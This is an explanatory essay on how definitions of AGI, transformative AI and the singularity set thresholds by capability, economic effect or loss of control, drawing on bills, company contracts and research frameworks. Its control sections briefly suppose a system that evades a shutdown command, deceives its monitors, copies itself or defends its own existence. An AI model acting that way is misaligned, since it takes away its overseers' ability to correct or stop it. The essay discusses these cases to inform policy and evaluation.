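# Capability, economic effect or loss of control: how definitions of AGI, transformative AI and the singularity set their thresholds

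## What a threshold definition does and what it can be based on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though the exact wording varies. *AGI*, a briefing from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, reserves the term for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert would, even on projects that last for months. Transformative AI is AI whose effects on society are comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution, a comparison the researcher Holden Karnofsky introduced in 2016. Such AI need not be general. Convergence Analysis, a research group, gives the example of a narrow system that ends scarcity by revolutionising energy production. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological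 change becomes too fast for people to predict or, in some versions, to control.

Companies name these thresholds as goals, forecasters put dates on them, and lawmakers have begun to write some of them into bills. People who use the terms agree that AI becomes a different kind of thing at some point, but they disagree about where that point is, and often about what evidence would show that AI has reached it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, describes AGI as a family of related concepts and lists eight definitions from forecasting and industry. One is based on performance in most human professions, another on the automation of AI research, and another on economic change.

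### Definition, threshold, proxy and trigger

A rule such as "a developer must notify the government once it has built AGI" has four parts, which people tend to conflate when they argue about AGI. The definition names the property that matters, such as the ability to do cognitive work. The threshold is the level at which a system counts as AGI, such as doing 90% of tasks as well as a professional. The proxy is something easy to measure that stands in for the property, such as a benchmark score or the amount of computation used in training. The trigger is the consequence of crossing the threshold, here the duty to notify.

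In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) separate the metric used in a regulation from the threshold and from the requirements on models above it. A legislator can change any one of these without changing the others. Their metric is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and their example of a threshold is 10^26 operations. Compute is easy to measure and outsiders can verify it, so they think it is a good way to identify models that deserve a closer look. They also call it a very crude proxy for risk and would not base most requirements on it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes the same position, on the grounds that a model's capabilities are already an imperfect proxy for its risk and compute is an even less direct one. Sarma and colleagues also point out that a given amount of compute does not determine how capable a model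 will be, and that a compute threshold gives developers a reason to game it.

The training compute figure of 10^26 operations is not a definition. If it were, a model trained with slightly less compute would be a different kind of thing, which nobody who proposed the figure believes.

The proxy need not resemble the property it stands for. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix and colleagues (2025) grade losses of control over AI by how severe and how lasting they are. They use estimates of economic damage to measure both. They set the threshold for an event of national importance at $1.4 billion, a figure they take from a US government risk assessment. They acknowledge that economic impact may not be the perfect proxy, and say they chose it because it was the most tractable.

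A former clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft shows how loosely the parts of a threshold definition can be connected. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) explains that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is hard to enforce in a contract. According to documents that the press reported in December 2024, the two companies had agreed that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. This test used profit as a proxy for performance, but because it required only the ability to earn the money, somebody would still have to judge that ability.

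In October 2025 the companies changed who would decide whether AGI had been reached. Under the terms in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI would declare AGI and an independent expert panel would verify the declaration. Verification would end the revenue share between the companies. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end on verification or in 2030, whichever came first. Six months later the companies dropped the AGI trigger, and *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The charter's definition of AGI did not change during this period.

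### Three possible bases

A definition can be based on what a system can do, on what it does to the economy and society, or on whether people can still direct, correct and stop it.

Capability is a property of the system. If a model can draft a sound contract in one office, a copy with the same tools can draft it in another, and an evaluator can test for this ability before the developer releases the model.

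A system's economic and social effects depend on the system itself, but also on its price, how many firms adopt it, and what the law lets them do with it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes this its main criticism of defining general intelligence by its effect on the labour market. It argues that such a definition combines a claim about capability with the economics of deployment, and that economic value is not a cognitive property. The paper also gives the best argument for such a definition, which is that the effect on work is what society cares about.

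Some definitions state their thresholds in economic terms but are closer to capability definitions. Convergence Analysis defines transformative AI as AI that "causes significant, irreversible changes" across society, but the research group Epoch, which it quotes, defines it as AI that would bring a change comparable to the industrial revolution "if deployed widely". A system can meet Epoch's definition on the day its developer finishes it, because the definition relies on a forecast of what the system would do. Forecasters use a similar standard when they ask whether AI could feasibly automate more than ninety percent of economic roles, even if no employer has adopted it.

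Controllability is the ability of the people responsible for a system to direct it, correct it and shut it down reliably. It is better understood as a relation between the system, its safeguards and the people who oversee it than as a feature of the model alone. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) describes three requirements on the human side: override options that work under real conditions, operators who understand what is going on, and the authority to make the final decision. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds enough time to respond. It also describes a case in which the off switch works but control has still been lost, because the organisation that is allowed to shut the system down has no acceptable way to keep essential services running without it.

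Two terms from *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) help separate a model's own behaviour from the controls around it. Corrigibility is a model's lack of resistance to its developers' attempts to correct it. Governability is the ability of developers and deployers to prevent and limit unintended consequences, including by disengaging the model if necessary. A corrigible model is still badly governed if nobody monitors it, while a model that resists correction may be governable if its permissions are narrow and its monitors are good. The paper therefore calls for evaluators to test whether the safeguards would hold even when a model is unreliable and nobody has noticed.

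Safety engineers have long made a similar argument about safety. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) restates their position that one can judge safety only by examining all the components together with the environment they operate in. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) dismisses as "technical artifice" claims that a component is safe when they don't specify a context of use.

The same model can therefore be controllable in one setting and not in another. A bank might run it on its own servers, with a log of every action, narrow permissions and an engineer on call who can revoke them. Someone else might download it and leave it running overnight on rented machines with access to email and a payment account. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, notes that developers cannot recall open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and that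 users can remove the safeguards more easily and run the models where nobody is monitoring.

Calling an AI system "out of control" is incomplete without saying whose control is meant. If someone downloads a copy of a model, the developer loses control of that copy, but the person who downloaded it may control it well. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that control comes in degrees and is always relative to who has it and at what level. It defines control more widely than usual, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, a court swamped with AI-generated fake evidence has lost some control even though no AI system has gained any. The paper notes that much of the literature uses "loss of control" more narrowly, to mean that people can no longer constrain the AI system itself. The narrower sense is more useful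 for setting a threshold for AI systems, because many ordinary technologies would cross a threshold based on the wider one.

Whether people can control a model also depends on the model itself. If it deceives its monitors or copies itself to other machines, people can control it in fewer settings. If no one could control it in any setting, uncontrollability would in practice be a property of the model, and a definition could treat it as one. Establishing this would require showing that no realistic combination of safeguards and overseers is enough, which a test in a single setting cannot do.

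### One system, three verdicts

Suppose a company builds a system that does 95% of office tasks at expert level. Only that company uses it, and its staff can shut it down at will.

The system meets the capability threshold, or very nearly does. It fits METR's wording as long as the 95% includes the long projects. A stricter definition that also counts physical work or requires 99% would exclude it, but that definition would still be based on capability and would differ only in where it sets the threshold.

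The system has not crossed a threshold based on economic and social effects. The firm may be making large profits, but national figures for employment and productivity look as they did the year before. Under Epoch's conditional wording, the system could well have crossed, for the reason given above. It has not crossed a threshold based on loss of control either, because the people responsible for it can stop it whenever they like.

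Now change one fact at a time.

| Facts | Capability | Economic and social effects | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company uses it; shutdown works | Crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| Firms everywhere use it; shutdown works | Crossed | Crossed, once the effects arrive | Not crossed |
| One company uses it; shutdown fails | Crossed | Not crossed | Crossed |

Wide deployment changes only whether the system meets the economic threshold. The system is no more capable than it was when it had one customer. Even the economic change may not be immediate. Sarma and colleagues treat deployment and the onset of societal transformation as separate stages, and a system could sell well for a year before economic statistics change.

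In the failed shutdown, the engineers send the command and the system keeps running. Its test scores and the economy are unchanged, but the people responsible for it can no longer shut it down. This changes the verdict under a loss-of-control definition whether the model evaded the command or somebody let the credentials for the shutdown tool expire, although only the evasion would be a fact about the model. How clearly the case crosses the threshold depends on the definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves "loss of control" for systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", so the case may not meet that definition if an engineer can cut the power an hour later.

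Outside a thought experiment, these facts are less independent. If firms everywhere come to rely on the system for payroll and logistics, the shutdown command may still work while nobody dares to send it. Wide deployment would then also have changed whether the system counts as under control, even though the model stayed the same.

### What depends on the choice

The basis of a threshold determines who has to measure what. A capability threshold needs evaluators with access to the model, ideally before release. An economic threshold needs statistical agencies, which don't need access to a model. A control threshold needs somebody to inspect the whole arrangement around the model by running shutdown drills, checking who holds the permissions, and testing whether the monitors catch a model that misbehaves. In the case of the invented company, a labour ministry would see nothing, while an evaluator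 would see a system at expert level but could not tell from the scores alone whether anybody could stop it.

A threshold definition also determines when a warning is triggered. The RAND study suggests that safety and security measures should respond to capabilities, which can be dangerous before they are widespread, while labour and education policy can follow economic change. That seems right but incomplete, because it doesn't make clear when to respond to a loss of control. A warning triggered by a failed shutdown may come too late to be useful, while one triggered by a failed drill could come long before a system is general or economically important. The timing is difficult because of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.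 Sarma and colleagues report that in wargames RAND ran in 2024, the policies participants recommended varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

Another question is who may declare that a threshold has been crossed. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither Brockman nor Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who made a similar claim, had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. OpenAI has a benchmark for economically valuable work, GDPval, but left it out of the launch materials, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches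 GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*.

Reporters asked Brockman at the briefing whether this was a formal declaration. He replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). If OpenAI had formally declared AGI in March, an expert panel would have had to examine the claim, and Microsoft's revenue share would have depended on the answer. The September claim had no such consequences. No public authority had to check it before release either. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the American review is voluntary and that Europe has no pre-release check.

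Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that by late November Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes. Safeguards would have to be in place before each step up in capability, so the companies would need an agreed judge of both capability and safeguards.

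## The case for defining the threshold by capability

People who define AGI by capability want a threshold that gives warning. A system must be able to do a task before it can do it in a hospital or a hacking campaign, so capability comes before both the benefits and the harms of AI. An authority that waits for these effects learns of them after release, when it has fewer options. Evaluators can test for capability before release because it is a property of the system itself.

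*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes judging a system by its potential rather than its deployment. Under this rule, demonstrating that a system could substitute for labour is enough, even if no employer has used it to replace anyone. The aim is to keep legal, social and safety obstacles to deployment from affecting the measurement. The rule also lets a cautious developer find out whether its system is AGI without releasing it, which a threshold based on deployment would not.

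Supporters of a capability threshold want it to depend on what a system accomplishes, not how. A system could then meet it without thinking as people do or being conscious. This helps evaluators, because scientists have no agreed test for consciousness.

### From Gubrud's definition to OpenAI's

Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in a paper on nanotechnology and international security. As METR quotes him, he meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", have a command of general knowledge, and could do almost any industrial or military job that would otherwise require a human mind. The last condition is a demanding capability test. The first partly concerns how a system works, and Morris and colleagues consider it unnecessary. Modern language models do not depend on human-like learning, and their success suggests that a machine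 can match people without resembling a brain.

According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Shane Legg independently coined the term "AGI" in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. The book described AGI systems as having "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" and as able to learn to solve problems new to them. Legg described AGI more simply, as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do.

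OpenAI's 2018 charter also requires autonomy. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Requiring autonomy excludes a model that gives excellent answers but needs a person to set up and check each step. Specifying economically valuable work limits the tasks to those somebody pays for, which gives evaluators a set of tasks to sample from. Morris and colleagues like this yardstick but object that some abilities associated with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no well-defined price, and that the wording implies somebody must deploy a system to realise its value. The second objection seems too strong, because a developer can give a model and a group of professionals the same sample of paid work and compare the results without selling anything.

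The charter also bases a commitment on its definition of AGI. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI commits to stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The commitment therefore depends on a forecast that somebody is about to cross the threshold, which leaves time to act but also room to dispute the forecast. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) restates the company's mission without defining AGI. He expects periods in which OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further, but doesn't specify what would trigger them.

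### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues rate a system on performance (the depth of its abilities) and generality (their breadth). They measure performance against adults who have the relevant skill, so they would compare a system's English writing only with that of people fluent in English. For generality, they distinguish narrow systems, which do a clearly scoped set of tasks, from general ones, which do a wide range of non-physical tasks and can learn new skills.

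| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | Idea of AGI that fits the general version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | The claim that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | Legg's description |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile | Grammar checkers | – |
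| 4. Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue | OpenAI's charter |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | Superintelligence |

Two people can therefore both say "AGI" and be as far apart as a median professional and the best in a hundred.

A system's rating is the minimum level it achieves on most tasks. In September 2023, the leading chatbots wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but performed most other tasks at the Emerging level, so Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging AGI. That rating is now three years old and matters less than the method used to reach it.

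The method has a gap because Morris and colleagues do not define "most". They do not settle which tasks count or what share of them a system must pass, though they expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since individual people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. They describe how a benchmark should work but do not propose one. Testers would keep adding new tasks, and a system that kept passing would count as general for practical purposes, even if somebody could in theory still find a task it failed. Finding ordinary human tasks that the system cannot do would show that it had not reached the level. This makes a claim of AGI easier to refute than to confirm, and an authority would have to decide when to stop looking for failures.

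According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that the framework treats every system as either narrow or general. Their own scheme, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), has five levels of generality, the highest for an agent that can do all human cognitive tasks. This scheme describes a system that can handle law and accounting but not physics more fairly, though a legislator would still have to decide which of the five levels should have consequences.

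### Which people the system has to match

Companies' definitions of AGI compare it with "humans" but rarely say which ones. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) points out that this could mean the best person at each task, a random person, an average person or even humanity as a whole. The choice determines whether a poor system for translating from Hungarian would meet the threshold. It would beat nearly all adults, since most know no Hungarian, but a median professional translator is much harder to beat.

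Google DeepMind's later framework, by Burnell and colleagues, compares AI systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. They would do the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions and access to the same tools. Levels of AGI used skilled adults instead, although Morris and Legg worked on both papers. For a specialised task such as drafting a contract, the new group sets a much lower threshold, so a system could beat its median and still fall short of the median skilled adult.

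The framework divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. For each faculty, evaluators calculate the percentage of the human sample that the system outperforms, which gives a profile rather than a single score. A system above the median in every faculty would match at least half the sample in each, and one at the 99th percentile in all of them would match almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues do not say which profile amounts to AGI, and they would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions even from the 99th-percentile profile.

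They also ask for private test questions, so that developers cannot train on them, and for an independent party to audit the tasks and results. They found that many of the tests they need do not exist yet, with large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition to help fill these gaps.

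### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", and measures this with a single score. Ten broad abilities carry 10 points each, and a score of 100 means AGI. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists derived from more than a century of ability tests and that underlies most modern IQ tests.

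Each ability is worth 10 points, divided in fixed shares among narrower skills. For on-the-spot reasoning, deduction is worth 2 points, induction 4, understanding other people's mental states 2, planning 1 and adapting to unstated rules 1. GPT-5 scored 7, with full marks for deduction, mental states and planning, half marks for induction and none for adaptation.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
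|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total more than doubled in two years, and both scores predate GPT-6 Astra. But both models scored zero for memory storage, which can't be seen from the total. Neither could retain new information from one session to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how developers work around such weaknesses, for example by putting an entire codebase into the model's working memory. This is expensive and does not scale to tasks that need weeks of accumulated context.

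Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90% with no long-term memory at all, which they compare to amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead combines the ten scores differently, on the grounds that in people an extreme deficiency in one ability usually impairs the whole. It calculates the total with a range of exponents, which control how far a strength can make up for a weakness. An exponent of 1 gives the ordinary average, on which GPT-5 scores 57%. As the exponent approaches 0, the total approaches the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so a single score of zero makes the total zero.

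For a legal threshold, a minimum in each ability would make more sense than either. A law that set the threshold at 90 points would cover the system with amnesia but not one that scored 89 with no serious weakness.

The score also depends heavily on the person grading. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits the definition with taking its list of abilities from an established theory, which its proponents cannot revise to suit a result. But setting the weights, adapting human tests to machines and deciding how to add up the points still require judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed dataset, and anyone may grade a model by hand. This makes the test harder to game, but a company and a regulator could publish different totals for the same model.

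### Learning new skills

François Chollet's objection applies to all these scores. As Fletcher and Khan summarise his 2019 paper, a developer can achieve high performance on a task with enough data or narrow optimisation, so performance is weak evidence of how well the system generalises. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Suppose two systems get the same score on an accountancy exam, one after training on 100,000 past papers and the other after reading a textbook. The second is far more intelligent by this definition.

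Other researchers have adopted part of this idea. Morris and colleagues make the ability to learn new skills a condition of generality, and Burnell and colleagues include learning among their ten faculties. Hendrycks and colleagues include the kind of abstract reasoning that ARC-AGI, the puzzle challenge Chollet started, is designed to measure. But this reasoning is only one part of one ability in their scheme, so a system that learned very inefficiently could still earn most of the points.

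Chollet's definition also exposes a weakness in the case for testing before release. A system that learns quickly may pick up skills in use that it lacked when it was tested. New tools have a similar effect. Burnell and colleagues recommend evaluating the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together. They acknowledge that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. A customer who connects a model to better tools can therefore take it across a capability threshold without changing the model, so a definition based on capability has to specify which tools count as part of the system.

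### The definition that Congress left out

*S. 2604*, a bill that Senator Mike Rounds introduced in the U.S. Senate on 31 July 2025, defined AGI by capability, as systems with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", as distinct from narrow systems designed for specific tasks. The bill did not specify which humans to compare systems with or how many tasks count as "most". "Potential" is also ambiguous, since it could mean what a finished system can do before anyone deploys it, as in *Levels of AGI*, or what a system might become with further development.

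These choices mattered little because the bill would not have regulated developers. It would have required the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee of senior officials to study the path to AGI, its military uses and the threat from adversaries who had it. The Senate referred the bill to its Armed Services Committee the day it was introduced, and BillTrack50's *US S2604* (2025) lists no later action.

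A provision for a similar committee did become law in December 2025, as part of the annual defence authorisation act. The enacted text requires the committee to prepare policy for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", but does not define the term (reproduced in the policy database AGORA as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, 2025). An earlier version of the act had the same definition as S. 2604, according to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026).

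The enacted section also adds technical guardrails to the "ethical and policy guardrails" in S. 2604, along with an assessment of whether people can override AI through technical, policy or other operational controls. The final law therefore focuses less than the bill on what AGI is and more on whether commanders can stay in charge of it.

The committee will have to supply its own definition, but Congress gave it no dedicated staff or budget. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by 30 June 2026 that the Pentagon had set it up, although the deadline was 1 April. Its report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027. The federal government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*), so the term covers every AI system and cannot mark a threshold.

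### Whether anyone can stop the system

None of these scores measure whether people can shut a system down. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues leaves out autonomous agency, and Burnell and colleagues leave out "propensities", or what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. They consider propensities critical for decisions about deployment, but outside the scope of a framework for cognitive ability.

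Defenders of capability definitions can reply that they never meant to measure capability alone. Levels of AGI has a separate scale for autonomy, which runs from 0, where a person does everything, to 5, where a fully autonomous agent does the work. At levels 1 to 4, AI acts as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator and an expert, respectively. Greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible but does not require them. A company could build an Exceptional AGI and let it act only as a consultant, when asked. Morris and colleagues argue that capability and autonomy together are a better guide to risk than capability alone.

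*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) clearly separates capability from autonomy. It describes one agent, with the same model, tools and working environment, at five levels of autonomy that differ only in the user's role. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) applies this idea inside a large company, where an assessment of what an agent can do informs, but does not decide, how much autonomy the agent may have.

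These scales supply part of what is missing by showing how many decisions a person still makes, and so how likely somebody is to notice when something goes wrong. But an autonomy level describes an arrangement that the designers chose. It does not show that the system will keep to it or that a shutdown command will work. For the highest level in Levels of AGI, Morris and colleagues even take it as implicit that a fully autonomous system acts as people intend without continuous oversight and knows when to consult them, but a regulator would want evidence of this.

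A better reply is that evading control is itself a capability that evaluators can test. Morris and colleagues lean towards including dangerous abilities such as deception in an AGI benchmark, provided the tests run in isolation. Hendrycks and colleagues define a "Self-Sustaining AI" that can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. If a system plainly lacked these abilities, an authority would have good reason to think it could regain control. If the system had them, the authority would still not know whether the system was inclined to use them or whether the safeguards would hold.

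### What an authority would have to monitor

An authority that used a capability definition would need access to models before release and would have to retest them whenever developers added tools or lasting memory. It would need private test questions, an auditor independent of the developer, and a human comparison sample specified in advance. It would also have to fix the details that the definitions leave open, especially the share of tasks a system must pass and the minimum score it needs in each ability. Burnell and colleagues warn that the same system can give wildly different results when it repeats a complex task, so a single passing result near the threshold would be weak evidence that the system had reached it.

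Even a well-run programme of this kind would not detect wide adoption or failed shutdowns, and it could also miss dangerous systems that are not general. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that may arrive before AGI, including "Pandemic AI", which can engineer and produce a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI", which can carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure. Companies' own safety policies set separate thresholds for particular dangerous capabilities, and a law based on AGI alone would need something similar. Otherwise, a system that could design a pathogen but could not remember earlier conversations would stay below the law's threshold.

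## The case for defining the threshold by economic and social effects

People who define the threshold by economic and social effects argue that AI matters for what it changes, and that people can recognise a change in how they work or fight wars without settling what intelligence is. Historians, for example, agree that steam power transformed Britain without first having to decide how closely an engine's abilities match a horse's.

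Defining the threshold by effects avoids several disputes that capability definitions leave open, such as which people a system has to match and what share of tasks it has to pass. The threshold is also harder to game, because a developer can train a model on a benchmark's questions but has no comparable way to manipulate a country's wages and output. The effects need not be economic, and the AI Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Transformative AI* includes those that come through state power and international security.

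### Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI

Holden Karnofsky needed the term "transformative AI" to help Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, decide what to fund. Open Philanthropy judged a cause partly by how many people it affected and how deeply, so Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, started from the most significant developments in history, which he took to be the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and considered whether AI could match them. His short definition of transformative AI is AI that brings about a transition comparable to one of those revolutions.

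Many readers took "transformative AI" to mean something much smaller than Open Philanthropy intended, like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business commentary. Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* corrects them by charting six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On these measures, the change after the industrial revolution was much larger than the changes around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

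The short definition leaves a lot to judgement, so Karnofsky added a longer one, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

- It could do everything human scientists do in developing another technology, which later gets most of the credit for a transition on this scale.
- It could do, unaided and at about the cost of employing people, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of world wages.
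- It could itself be the main driver of such a transition, for example as surveillance technology or autonomous weapons.

The condition about surveillance and weapons depends entirely on effects. The condition about jobs is different because an evaluator could in principle check it before any employer had bought the system. Unlike most capability tests, though, it includes a price. A system that drafted contracts as well as a lawyer, but at ten times the lawyer's fee, would not count. The condition about science requires judging what AI can do and, much later, which technology deserves the credit. Karnofsky acknowledges that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other, though he thinks AI that met the longer one would quite likely meet the shorter one too.

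### Degrees of transformation and irreversible change

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, still found the comparison with the industrial revolution too vague. They also noticed that consultants and governments were already using "transforming" to describe AI's effect on finance or American life, and meant far less by it than Karnofsky did. They therefore graded transformations by breadth (how many parts of life change) and extremity (how large the change is).

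| Level | Change the AI could bring | Historical comparison | AI that might bring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Practically irreversible change, mainly in one domain such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons | Mass surveillance, drone swarms |
| Transformative | Practically irreversible change in most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Widely used language interfaces, automated decision-making |
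| Radically transformative | Change that is also extreme enough to alter radically the measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that together do most economically relevant tasks |

Karnofsky's short definition corresponds to Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's radical level, so they would call an AI technology with the impact of electricity "transformative" but he would not. They think the kind of AI available when they wrote could already be narrowly transformative if governments and armies used it widely enough, so the lowest threshold might not require any further technical progress.

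Every level requires the change to be practically irreversible, meaning that once it has occurred, no group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo it. Electricity qualifies because removing it would disrupt healthcare and trade and very likely cause catastrophic loss of life. Nuclear weapons qualify because they permanently changed the calculations of great powers.

This condition usefully excludes fashions and investment booms that end in a crash, but it also excludes serious harms that people can repair. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone leave out racial and gender bias in AI systems for this reason. By the same logic, ten years of mass unemployment would not count if employment then recovered. A change can also be permanent without being important. One of their examples of a technology that is hard to abandon is the QWERTY keyboard, whose layout has lasted nearly 140 years.

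A more serious difficulty is that a regulator that waited for proof of a practically irreversible change would be too late to undo it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define their levels by the *potential* for such change, because nobody can be certain in advance what effects a system will have. This makes an early warning possible, but its reliability depends on the forecast behind it.

### Tests based on growth and hiring

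Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, prefers a test based on published statistics. In *Satya Nadella*, a February 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he called companies' own claims to have reached an AGI milestone "nonsensical benchmark hacking". He argued that if AI is like the Industrial Revolution, it should produce similar growth, and his benchmark was the world economy growing at 10% a year. For developed countries, he suggested 5% after inflation. Researchers who study "explosive growth" usually mean world output growing by 30% a year or more.

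Output doubles in log 2 / log(1 + g) years, where g is the annual growth rate. At 10% growth, this is log 2 / log 1.1, or 7.3 years.

| Growth per year | Years for output to double | Output after ten years (today = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 3%, close to the recent world rate | 23.4 | 134 |
| 5% | 14.2 | 163 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 259 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 1,379 |

At 3% annual growth, output doubles in about 23 years, whereas at 30% it would double in less than three.

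These tests are much stricter than the comparison with the Industrial Revolution that inspired them. Economic historians generally put Britain's growth in that period at under 3% a year, which would fail Nadella's test. The period was revolutionary because growth continued and accelerated over generations, which a single year's figure cannot show.

A 10% threshold can also produce false alarms. Nadella did not say whether his world figure was adjusted for inflation. If it was not, high inflation alone could push the world economy past the threshold. China grew at around 10% a year for long periods before modern AI existed. A legislator using the test would therefore have to specify real growth for the whole world over a minimum number of years, and would still need to show that AI caused it.

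In *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025), a podcast transcript, the Anthropic co-founder favours a hiring test that he credits to others. It adapts Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person. An employer contracts an agent for a particular job for one to three months. If the employer then decides to hire the agent and it turns out to be a machine, it passes the test for that job. Mann would call AI transformative once it passes for about half of all jobs, weighted by pay. He compares this to the basket of goods used to measure inflation.

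Weighting jobs by pay can change which AI crosses the threshold. Imagine an economy with 80 clerks who earn $40,000 each and 20 lawyers who earn $200,000 each. The lawyers hold 20% of the jobs but earn 56% of the pay. AI that could pass only as a lawyer would cross Mann's threshold, while AI that could pass only as a clerk would not, even though it could do four times as many jobs. Either AI would cross Karnofsky's threshold, which requires a majority of jobs or a majority of wages.

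The date of the basket matters too. If competition from AI halves the lawyers' pay, their share of total pay falls to 38%. If statisticians then update the weights, AI drops back below the threshold without having lost any ability. Karnofsky avoids this by fixing the basket as the jobs of 2016, but a fixed basket gradually goes out of date. Machines can now do most of what workers did in 1800, when most people farmed, but we can infer little from that about today's jobs.

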